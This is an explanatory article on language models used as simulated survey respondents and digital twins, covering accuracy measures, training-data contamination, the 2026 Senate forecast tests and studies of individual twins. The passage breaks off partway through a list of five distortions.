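# Language models as simulated audiences and how well they predict human reactions

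## What a simulated audience is and how its accuracy is measured

A simulated audience is one or more outputs of a language model that stand in for the reactions of real people. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Someone who wants to know how voters will answer a question, or how readers will react to a draft, can describe those people to the model, enter the question or draft, and collect thousands of answers without contacting anyone. Some firms now sell these answers as a substitute for interviews. They are appealing partly because real interviews have become hard to get. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a study from the polling firm Verasight, estimates that only 0.5 to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster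 calls and texts them.

There is no single answer to whether simulated responses can replace real ones, because a simulation can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, it may overrate every draft by the same amount and still identify the best one. It may also match the national average but be badly wrong about the groups within the country.

### From persona to total

Researchers usually start with a persona prompt, which describes a person for the model to answer as. One from an early experiment reads in part: "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." The question, or the text to react to, follows the description. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The researcher can record these probabilities, or draw one answer at random in proportion to them and repeat the draw to see how the answers vary. The researcher then puts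 the same question to hundreds or thousands of other personas.

The mix of personas may not match the population, so the totals need weighting. Suppose 30% of the simulated adults under forty approve of a policy, and 50% of the older ones do. If 40% of real adults are under forty, the weighted total is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42%, regardless of how many personas of each age the researcher ran. The general formula is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), where V is an answer, B is a background, and the sum is over all backgrounds. P(B), the share of people with each background, comes from a census. P(V | B), the chance of an answer given the background, comes from the model, and weighting can't correct errors in it.

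Morris and colleagues built a synthetic poll along these lines and tried to give the method its best chance. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from US Census Bureau records, used the answers of about 15,000 real respondents to predict each one's party, ideology and 2024 vote, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 give a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. They then weighted the results to match the population. Raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 percentage points to 6.7. In a real poll, a bigger sample reduces the random error from who happens to answer. In this synthetic poll, the error came from the model's probabilities, so adding personas barely reduced it.

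Answers produced this way from many personas form a synthetic sample, also called a silicon sample. A digital twin simulates one particular person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes its prompt as containing an archive of that person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts or other personal information. A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation, such as a customer seeking help from a service chatbot or a patient with whom a trainee counsellor practises, so it has to stay believable over many turns. Researchers don't always use these labels consistently. Morris and colleagues call their personas "digital twins", but "synthetic sample" would be more exact because statistical models supplied each persona's political views.

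Some survey researchers also object to that term. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), prefer "synthetic responses" because the method estimates what a specified set of people would say without using a sampling design. Under AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review 2* (2026), generated cases would not count as "participants", and researchers should not call data created by AI a "poll" or a "survey".

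### Two early papers

The term "silicon sample" comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took respondents to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, a leading academic survey of US voters, and wrote a persona for each from up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. They had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence about whom this person had voted for. They counted the vote as Republican if the model gave the Republican candidate more than half of the probability. The simulated vote matched the respondent's reported vote in 85%, 87% and 89% of cases in the three elections, figures that others have since rounded to 90%.

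This result was striking for its time, but much of the accuracy came from the personas, since it is easy to guess the vote of someone described as a "strong Republican". Agreement was 97% among strong partisans in every election, but only between 53% and 62% among independents who leaned to neither party, not far above chance. Agreement with individuals rose from one election to the next, yet the estimate of the overall vote got worse, missing the Republican share among respondents by 1.3 points in 2012, 4.5 in 2016 and 6.0 in 2020. Both can happen because wrong guesses about individuals cancel out in the total when they are split evenly between the two sides, but add up when they favor one side.

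Argyle and colleagues aimed for what they called algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They did not promise to simulate specific individuals. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked which people the models resemble. They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups within it. Every group's answers were closer to the general public's than any model's were. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's, and a model could assign more than 99% probability to a single answer where real people disagreed. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because predicting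 a person's vote from their party is much easier than predicting opinions on 1,498 questions, and accuracy on the first task is little evidence of accuracy on the second.

### Five drafts and three simulators

A small example can illustrate most of the measures that researchers use. Suppose a charity has five drafts of a letter. A large group of readers rates each draft from 1 to 5, and the charity also tests the drafts on three simulated audiences.

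| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 | Average | Mean absolute error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | | |
| Simulator A | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulator B | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Simulator C | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.56 | undefined |

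The average bias is Σ(sᵢ − hᵢ) / n, where hᵢ is the average human rating of draft i, sᵢ is the simulated one and n is the number of drafts. For both A and B it is +1.0, a positivity bias, meaning that the simulated reactions are on average more favourable than the real ones. The mean absolute error, MAE = Σ|sᵢ − hᵢ| / n, ignores the direction of each miss, so misses in opposite directions cannot cancel. A and B tie on this measure too.

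Yet only A is useful to the charity. It ranks the drafts in the same order as the readers do, so the charity would rightly send draft 5. B scores draft 2 highest, though the readers liked only draft 1 less. C has no average bias and the smallest mean absolute error of the three, but it gives every draft the same score, so the charity can't use it to choose. Neither bias nor mean absolute error measures discrimination, which is the ability to rank better items above worse ones as people would.

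Correlation comes closer. It compares the ups and downs of two sets of numbers around their own averages, s̄ and h̄:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

The result runs from −1 to 1. A scores a perfect 1, because adding a point to everything leaves the ups and downs as they were, which also means that correlation is blind to positivity bias. B scores 0.28. For C the formula divides by zero. B and C both suffer from compression, meaning that their answers differ less than human answers do: the readers' averages span two full points, B's span 0.2 and C's span nothing. (Five drafts are far too few for a real test, where a correlation of 0.28 could easily be luck.)

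A's error is also much easier to correct than B's. Subtracting one point from each of A's scores makes them exactly right, while the same correction only reduces B's mean absolute error to 0.56, which is C's error without any correction.

When the same readers rate something again a month later, some will change their ratings unpredictably. Test-retest reliability measures how consistent people's answers are. It is the correlation r(x, y) across people between their first answer x and their later answer y to the same question or, for multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that stay the same. This consistency limits how accurately a simulator can predict people's answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey that had put the same questions to the same people about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61% of the variance in how people departed from the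 average answer was stable and 39% was noise, so even an ideal simulator could explain only the 61%.

Researchers often divide a simulator's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. If readers repeat 80% of their answers and the simulator matches 68%, its normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%. For a poll's total, the equivalent of asking people again is running a second poll. Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from their real data to measure how much such polls vary by chance, and they compared the synthetic poll's error with that variation rather than with zero.

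### Right on one count, wrong on another

The averages in the table don show how readers' scores are spread. Draft 3 could average 3.0 because every reader gave it a 3, or because half gave it a 1 and half gave it a 5. A simulator that predicts a 3 for every reader gets the average right in both cases, but in the second it misses the most important fact about the draft, which is that it divides readers. To compare whole distributions, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift per reader along the answer scale that turns one distribution into the other. In the second case, every reader has to move two steps, so the distance is 2 even though the averages agree.

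Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found this gap in a Korean experiment on purchases of instant noodles. The models tracked the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. For the quantity bought, however, no model beat a baseline that ignored the conditions and repeated the overall human distribution. Even a model that matched the human averages well could be further from the human distribution than that baseline.

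A simulator can get the distribution of answers right but attach the answers to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling a simulator's answers to a question among the personas would not change their average or spread. They also explain how a simulator with no information about individuals can score well. For example, it might predict 2.0 for every reader on draft 1, 2.6 for every reader on draft 2, and so on. If readers differ little, its errors stay small. Its predictions also rise from draft to draft as most readers' ratings do, so the correlation across drafts can be high. Only a correlation across readers within one draft tests whether a simulator can tell readers apart, which this one cannot do. Of the 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers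 over several questions.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) likewise reports that models recovered differences between countries in the European Social Survey but almost nothing about individuals. An average of neighbouring countries predicted the country levels better than the models did. This comparison is worth asking for whenever someone reports high accuracy.

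A simulated poll can be inaccurate for subgroups even when its topline, the result for the whole population, is tolerable. In the synthetic poll by Morris and colleagues, the mean absolute error was 6.6 points for toplines, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough and the simulated Democrats not left-leaning enough, so the two errors partly cancelled in the total. A researcher may also want to know how answers are related, for example whether people who distrust doctors also distrust vaccines. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that scoring answers one question at a time does not test such relationships, whether the score concerns individuals or distributions.

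Users often care about a change rather than a level. A treatment effect is the difference that a message or other intervention makes. In the simplest case, it is the average answer with the intervention minus the average answer without it. Replacing draft 1 with draft 5 raises the readers' rating by 2.0. Simulator A also gives 2.0, despite its inflated levels, while B gives 0.1 and C gives zero. Getting the direction right is a weaker achievement than it may seem, because a simulator that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management studies by Cui and colleagues, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But up to 83% of the effects that had not been statistically significant in people were significant in the models.

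High accuracy on single answers does not prevent this problem. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which 90% of predicted labels were correct, yet an analysis that used them in place of human labels was still off by roughly 30%. If a simulator's estimates are slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for another, the two errors add up when the groups are compared.

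All of these measures can use people's answers as the standard, but people do not always do what they say. A reader may rate a letter 4.0 and donate nothing. Economists call the rating a stated preference and the donation a revealed preference. A simulator that predicts ratings perfectly will predict donations only as well as the ratings themselves do.

So the right test depends on how the simulated audience is used. Rothschild and colleagues advise those who publish totals to show that the simulated distributions match human ones, and those who publish individual records to show accuracy for each respondent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also says that no single metric covers every kind of fidelity. The charity needs the ranking and can accept the inflated scores.

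### Tests on results the model may have read

Suppose the five letters went out last year and someone posted the ratings online. Simulator A may have ranked the letters perfectly because it learned what readers like in a letter, or because the ratings were in its training data. Its score would be the same either way, but only the first would help it predict how readers would rate a sixth draft.

This problem is called training-data contamination. In *The Memorization Problem*, a study of economic forecasting, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models could recall exact past values of economic and financial series, even when told to disregard everything after a given date. Tests detect only a lower bound on memorization, so a model may still have memorized data when a test finds no sign of it. Yet Hullman and colleagues report that in a review of 53 studies comparing models with human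 subjects, only one tested predictions on novel scenarios. Outsiders can seldom check for overlap, because developers of the largest commercial models typically publish the cutoff date of the training data but not the data.

Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, changed the details of three of the four classic experiments they ran on models. This makes it harder for a model to recite the original, but it may still recognize a famous finding when the names and numbers are new. Moon and colleagues used a stronger safeguard, choosing their noodle data partly because nobody had made them public. Researchers can also ask about events that happened after the training data end. GPT-3's training text stopped in 2019, so the 2020 vote in the study by Argyle and colleagues was a test of this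 kind, though party loyalties had hardly changed in the meantime.

In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. They gave the model price information along with household profiles from a Bank of England survey. Over short horizons, its answers tracked both the survey totals and the official statistics. A model can therefore do more than repeat its training data, at least when predicting totals, although the researchers also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked a consistent model of consumer price inflation.

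It is harder to say how much familiarity helps. The synthetic poll by Morris and colleagues missed approval of President Trump, on which pollsters have published thousands of results, by 2.1 points. It missed awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training, by 12.8 points. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because party and past vote almost determine approval of a president but are much weaker predictors of who has followed the news. The cleanest design is to record predictions before the outcome exists. Verasight did this in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, freezing its forecasts five weeks before election day.

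## Opinion polls: the 2026 Senate elections and the Pew tests

Elections are a clean test of a simulated audience because the result comes out on a known date and cannot be in any model's training data beforehand. They are also a fairly easy test, since party loyalty determines most votes. Verasight calls them "arguably a best-case scenario" for synthetic samples.

### Fourteen Senate races

For the Senate test, Morris, Leff and Enns extended their national synthetic poll to individual states. They started from a population frame, a table that estimates how many people have each combination of traits (21 million combinations in this case). They adjusted the frame to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 personas per state and used GPT-6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, to estimate the probabilities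 for each persona's vote. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them, along with the polling averages from the same day, with the preliminary returns of November 5.

| 14 Senate races | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
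| Error left once the lean is removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two parties' shares of the vote. A forecaster who predicts a Republican win by four points in a state that the Democrat carries by 4.3 misses the margin by 8.3 points. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count more than small ones.

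The third row follows from the first two, because the mean squared error is the square of the average lean plus the variance around it: √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0. So about half of the gap between the two methods comes from the synthetic forecasts' stronger lean. A constant error did no harm in the charity example, because the charity only had to rank its drafts, but a forecaster has to name a winner and learns the size of the lean only after the votes are counted. Even the direction of the lean was in dispute before the election. Morris (2026) writes in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that people were claiming in September that the polls underestimated Republicans.

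Part of the lean may have nothing to do with language models. *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that polls understated Democratic support by 3.4 points on average across 88 contests that Morris reviewed. Morris attributes most of the miss to pollsters guessing wrong about who would vote, since most good samples looked politically representative. Synthetic polls depend on the same kind of guess. Still, the synthetic forecasts leaned 1.9 points further than the polls did. They erred most among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024, groups for which party and past vote give a model little information.

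Verasight benchmarked the model's results by group against the CNN Voter Poll and found a correlation of 0.79. The model mostly got the direction of the divides between groups right but underestimated their size.

The test covers only 14 races. If two equally good methods made independent errors, one would come out ahead by at least this much about a third of the time. The races also aren't independent, since a national swing moves all of them together. But both methods were tested on the same races, so neither had an easier set. The test is decent evidence against the claim that synthetic polls are far better than real ones, and weak evidence about how far behind they are.

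The number of winners a method predicts correctly is even weaker evidence that it works, because one close race can change that number. Getting a single race right is also poor evidence. In Mississippi, the Democrat Scott Colom led by 4,669 votes out of 962,237 when the race was called, although every legitimate public poll had favored his opponent. Another poll showed a close contest, but Stevenson writes that it was fabricated by a company that said it was illustrating how badly the media and the polling industry vet polls.

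Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains when synthetic ones do badly, and Morris runs his own newsletter's polls with the firm. Because the team froze its forecasts, it couldn't adjust them once the votes were in. It could still have built a weaker simulator than a vendor would have, though it did use a leading model and also reported that the polls themselves had a bad year. The benchmark for groups is a bigger worry. Verasight (2026) reports that it contributed more than 7,000 responses in 2025 to The Voter Poll by SSRS, and lists CNN among the news organizations behind that poll. It is a primary contributor in 2026 as well. If the team used this poll as the benchmark, some of the "real" answers probably came from Verasight's own panel.

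For a broader test, the team also had the model answer several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey whose results were still unpublished.

### Questions that no election settles

The true answer to most poll questions is never known, so a model's answers can only be checked against a survey of people. Verasight has been making such comparisons since 2025, and how closely the answers matched has depended more on the topic of the question than on the choice of model.

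For the first report, the team wrote personas for 1,500 of its own respondents and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer three questions as each one. The model's estimate of President Trump's approval was about four points off, which is tolerable, but it predicted approval for about 20% of the respondents who disapproved of him. On whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, it put the wrong side ahead and gave almost no "don't know" answers. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, errors for subgroups in that first study averaged 10 points and reached 30 in the smallest groups. The newer models o3 and GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o-mini, according to a footnote that Verasight added to the first report.

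Giving the model more information did not reliably help either. For Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, researchers gave GPT-5 each person's turnout record and view of Trump's tariffs, and had it reason step by step. Some answers improved but others got worse, and the estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. In a later study of 52 questions, most of them not about politics, GPT-5.2 missed by an average of 14.5 points per response option. The researchers excluded questions that allow several answers from the main analysis because the results were so poor.

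The synthetic poll of June 2026, which drew its personas from Census records, was the attempt to do better. Its error was 1.8 points on the generic ballot, which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in their congressional district, and about the same on Trump approval. Two real polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by that much. The poll was further off on statehood for Washington, DC (8.8 points), deporting all undocumented immigrants (9.2), voting for a new party (10.1) and a budget trade-off (11.0). Morris and colleagues attribute the pattern to political identity, which accounts for more than 95% of the variance in Trump approval and the generic ballot but poorly predicts opinions that people have barely formed.

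The poll's worst miss was on awareness of events in Venezuela. The model's training cutoff can't be the only cause, because the question itself described the US airstrikes and the capture of President Maduro. But the model had no data on how closely the public had followed these events, which is what the question was meant to measure.

Two features of the test favored the simulator. The answers of the same 15,000 people supplied both the personas' politics and the benchmark. The prompt also included how often to expect "don't know", for instance 18 to 35% of the time on obscure policies, which is information that comes from real surveys.

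Mixing OpenAI's GPT with Anthropic's Claude barely changed the error, just as adding personas had barely changed it, so the two model families probably share their biases. Putting current news into the prompt made the predictions worse on most questions, because the personas' answers all moved toward the national picture in the news briefing. Having the model reason through each persona's party, history and news habits before answering helped most, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

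The 1.8-point error on the generic ballot in June is in each party's share of the vote, while the 8.3-point error in the Senate test is in the margin between the candidates. When two points move from one party to the other, each share changes by two and the margin by four, so an 8.3-point miss on the margin is roughly a four-point miss on each candidate's share. That is still about twice the June error, though the June poll was checked only against other surveys, not an actual vote.

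### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center published its own test in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined whether surveys of digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They also looked at timely topics, factual knowledge and the choice of AI model. The synthetic surveys did a poor job of estimating the public mood and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some responses look nearly universal. If 98% of simulated respondents agree on something that people argue about, the simulator has therefore probably overstated the agreement.

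Pew isn't neutral either. It bases its results on the views that real people report and does not use AI to create or model synthetic opinion, as Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) lists synthetic surveys alongside fake respondents among the things that made this election hard to poll.

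However, academics without a polling business have found the same weakness. In the working draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested large and small models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had more than 17,000 respondents. Every model in their comparison by party had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had median errors of 23.5 points for Republicans and 12.4 for Democrats. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was also larger for Black Democrats (20.8 points) than for white Democrats (16.5).

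Claude 3 Haiku was also the best of these models at matching individuals, getting 72% of their answers right. Always guessing the majority's answer would also have scored well, but the model made about 35% fewer errors than that method. According to Shor and colleagues, the models relied heavily on the respondent's party and much less on the rest of the profile.

The results also changed with the order of the details in the persona prompt, even though the person described was the same. The researchers took 200 respondents, shuffled the order of their demographic and ideological details 100 times, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 30 questions each time. The gap between the lowest and highest topline results was 6 points on the most stable question and 20 on the least stable, and it exceeded 10 points on 13 of the 30 questions. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or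 danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

These are the extremes of 100 runs. Most orderings gave results within a few points of each other, and some of the variation would have appeared even with a fixed order if the model sampled its answers at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be steadier. But a client who buys one synthetic poll sees the result of only one ordering and can't tell where in the range it fell. The usual margin of error doesn't include this variation, because it covers only chance differences in who answered.

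In an earlier study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas taken from real respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked how each persona felt about various social and political groups. The answers varied far less than people's did, and the same prompt gave different results over three months, as Verasight notes in its review of earlier work.

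### Too far apart or too close together

Correcting the error in simulated polls requires knowing whether they exaggerate or shrink the differences between groups. Pew finds that they exaggerate these differences, but Verasight finds that they shrink them, both between parties in June and between groups of voters in November.

The way researchers collect the answers could produce either result. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a bill, and a model encodes these figures exactly. If it always gives the likelier answer for each persona, every simulated Democrat supports the bill and every simulated Republican opposes it, so the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 100. If the researchers ask for probabilities instead, and the model shifts each one halfway toward 50%, support comes out at 60% among Democrats and 45% among Republicans, and the gap shrinks to 15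 points.

The evidence fits this fairly well. Verasight's first study asked for single answers, and the model exaggerated both sides on zoning. In June the team asked for probabilities instead, and the simulated parties moved toward an even split. Shor and colleagues collected one opinion per respondent, and 26 of the 27 models they compared overstated the ideological distance between the parties. The median cloud-based model overstated it by 262%. The near-universal answers in Pew's tests are also what we would expect from a model that keeps choosing the most likely response.

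But the personas also changed between Verasight's studies. In the first, each persona had the demographics and party of an actual respondent. In June, a separate statistical model assigned each political trait. Unless the team linked those assignments, the personas would have included too many mismatched people, such as Democrats who had voted for Trump. A party with many mismatched members will look too moderate whatever the language model does. Morris and colleagues call it paradoxical that the simulated parties were not uniform enough, while Black voters, young people and college graduates, who all lean heavily Democratic, did not have this problem. Mismatched traits would also explain this, because age and race came straight from Census records, so no mismatch could dilute those groups.

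A third possibility is that the questions differ. Nearly all Democrats vote for Democrats, so on vote choice a simulator can shrink the gap between parties much more than it can exaggerate it. On policy questions the real gaps are often modest, so a simulator can err in either direction. This may explain some of the compression in the Senate test, but it doesn't explain the June results, where most of the 16 questions were about policy or current events and the simulated parties were still too close together.

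Bisbee and colleagues found too little variation among individuals, and Shor and colleagues cite the same work for overstated polarization. Both findings can be true of the same data, because if every simulated Republican gives the standard Republican answer, Republicans differ too little from one another and too much from Democrats. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared how 52 attitudes are related to one another in 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. As the title indicates, the structures did not match.

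The method of collecting answers looks like the best explanation, with the assigned politics a plausible second for the June result. An easy test would be to give one model the same real respondents' profiles and questions twice, asking for single answers the first time and probabilities the second. If the gaps between groups go from too large to too small, the method explains most of the conflict. Until someone runs that test, buyers should ask how a vendor collected the answers before interpreting the size of a gap.

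### What campaigns can use

The firms that sell synthetic polls make larger claims than these tests support. *AI polls are fake polls*, an essay on the website of the election forecaster Nate Silver, describes two of them, Aaru and Electric Twin, presenting to pollsters and academics after the 2024 election. Headlines before that election had claimed that chatbots predict elections better than humans. Another vendor, StatSocial, reports in its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* that its twins have an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 5 to 6 for online panels that people join by choice and 1 to 3 for panels recruited at random. It also says the twins deliver results in under two hours.

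Verasight's results don't refute StatSocial's figure. StatSocial says it builds each twin from a real person's observed behavior, which may carry more information than a description of age, party and income. But the figure is the company's own. Its benchmarks come from organizations such as Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, and their published results could have been in a language model's training data, a possibility the Senate test was designed to rule out.

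A better argument for using synthetic polls in campaigns is that candidates for the state legislature, and Senate candidates in neglected states, often have no good real polls. Colom complained that forecasters' ratings of Mississippi as safely Republican had made it much harder to raise money. In races like his, a forecast that misses the margin by eight points may be better than nothing, and the Senate forecasts came within two points of the polling averages' error without any new interviews. Real polls also depend on a pollster's model of turnout, which apparently caused most of their error in 2026.

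The Senate simulation was least accurate for young people, independents and people who didn't vote in the last election. Campaigns want to know about these groups, and rarely pay to learn how loyal partisans will vote. A poor simulation can also be worse than no poll if donors mistake it for a real one. Colom complained that human forecasters' ratings discouraged his donors, and a synthetic poll that leaned 5.7 points too Republican could have had the same effect.

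Lower-stakes uses are easier to defend. A campaign can test a questionnaire's wording on simulated voters before paying for interviews, or look for arguments it has missed, because a bad answer at that stage does little harm. Greenwood (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a column in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, says synthetic respondents may offer some useful predictions but considers them fundamentally different from human beings. Verasight itself recommends treating them as exploratory signals. A vendor that wants campaigns to rely on them for more than that could freeze its forecasts before the next election, as Verasight did.

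## Copies of individual people

In a synthetic poll, two people of the same age, party and state get nearly the same persona prompt. A digital twin draws on one person's own record instead. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no record captures a whole person, so every twin is incomplete. Most of the dispute about twins is over whether they preserve what distinguishes one person from another.

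### Building a twin and testing it

The twins in the main studies need no special training. The researchers write out a person's record as text, put it in the prompt of an ordinary language model, add a new question and tell the model to answer as that person would. They then compare the model's answer with the person's real one, which they collected beforehand and kept out of the prompt. They also ask the person the same questions again a couple of weeks later to measure test-retest reliability.

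In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built copies of 1,052 Americans from interviews. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project, starting with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. A model then read each transcript in full and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person.

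The twins chose the same option as the people they copied 69% of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the twins' normalised accuracy, the study's well-known figure of 85%. Twins given only age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 71%.

The interviews are not public, so outsiders couldn't test other methods on them. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500* to fill that gap. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions covering demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. Each person took about two and a half hours to answer them, over four sessions. The researchers held back 88 questions, drawn from 16 classic experiments on human judgement and a study of what people would buy at various prices, and repeated them in the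 last session. The simulated twins' accuracy was 72%, against 82% for the people's own second answers, so their normalised accuracy was 88%. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 72% across more than a dozen variations in the model, the prompt and the format of the record.

"Accuracy" here includes partial credit. On a yes-or-no question the twin is either right or wrong, but on a scale its score is 1 − |t − h| / range, where t is the twin's answer and h is the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Bad guesses also score well on this measure, since someone who always answers 4 on that scale can never score below 50%. Random answers scored 59% on the held-back questions. The twins closed 56% of the gap between that score and the people's own consistency, a much less impressive figure than 88%, although both come from the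 same data.

### How 72% accuracy can go with a low correlation

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 72 say yes. Guessing "yes" for everyone is right 72% of the time and requires no information about any of them. Now suppose that a set of twins gives these answers:

| | Person says yes | Person says no |
|---|---|---|
| Twin says yes | 65 | 21 |
| Twin says no | 7 | 7 |

The twins are also right 72 times out of 100. The correlation between their answers and people's answers is (65 × 7 − 21 × 7) / √(86 × 14 × 72 × 28), or about 0.20. The twins' answers are somewhat informative, because half of the people they mark as a "no" really say no, compared with 28% of the whole group. But they miss 21 of the 28 people who say no. If a charity wanted to find likely refusers before phoning anyone, these twins would give it some help and guessing "yes" for everyone would give it none, even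 though the two methods are equally accurate.

Correlation can also rise while accuracy stays the same. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that sees only their demographics might answer 3 for both. With their full records, it might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the model now puts the two people in the right order.

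### Nineteen new studies on the same people

Peng and colleagues ran the most thorough test of twins so far. They invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and the researchers registered them all in advance. Some of the material was unpublished, so the model could not have seen it in training. Several members of the team had built *Twin-2K-500*, so they had no obvious reason to want the twins to fail.

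| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is close to the earlier 72%, but a model that knew nothing about the person did almost as well. The full record helped the model tell people apart, as the last column shows, though a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they computed them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues computed them across people for each question. As with the charity's drafts, only the correlation across people tests whether a simulator can tell them apart.

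A model with no information about any participant still reached 0.080. The preprint *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to participants sometimes seeing different versions of a question, which changed the model's answers. The same effect may account for some of the twins' 0.197.

The twins did not predict averages well either. Their average answer to a question typically missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. The researchers estimated that asking ten real people would give an average about as close. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini did not improve the overall results. The best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

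The twins' weak predictions are probably not due to the model alone. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical program on the same records, along with other participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 of those answers, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed about 180 of them to match the twins, which were given none. The twins therefore extracted a fair amount of information from the records, but either the records contained little about how people would react to these new situations or neither method could extract it.

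### The five distortions

The researchers then looked for patterns in the errors and described five. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the correlations.

The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is the same as compression. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.25 away from its person's answer and only 0.18 away from the answer of a model that knew nothing about the person.

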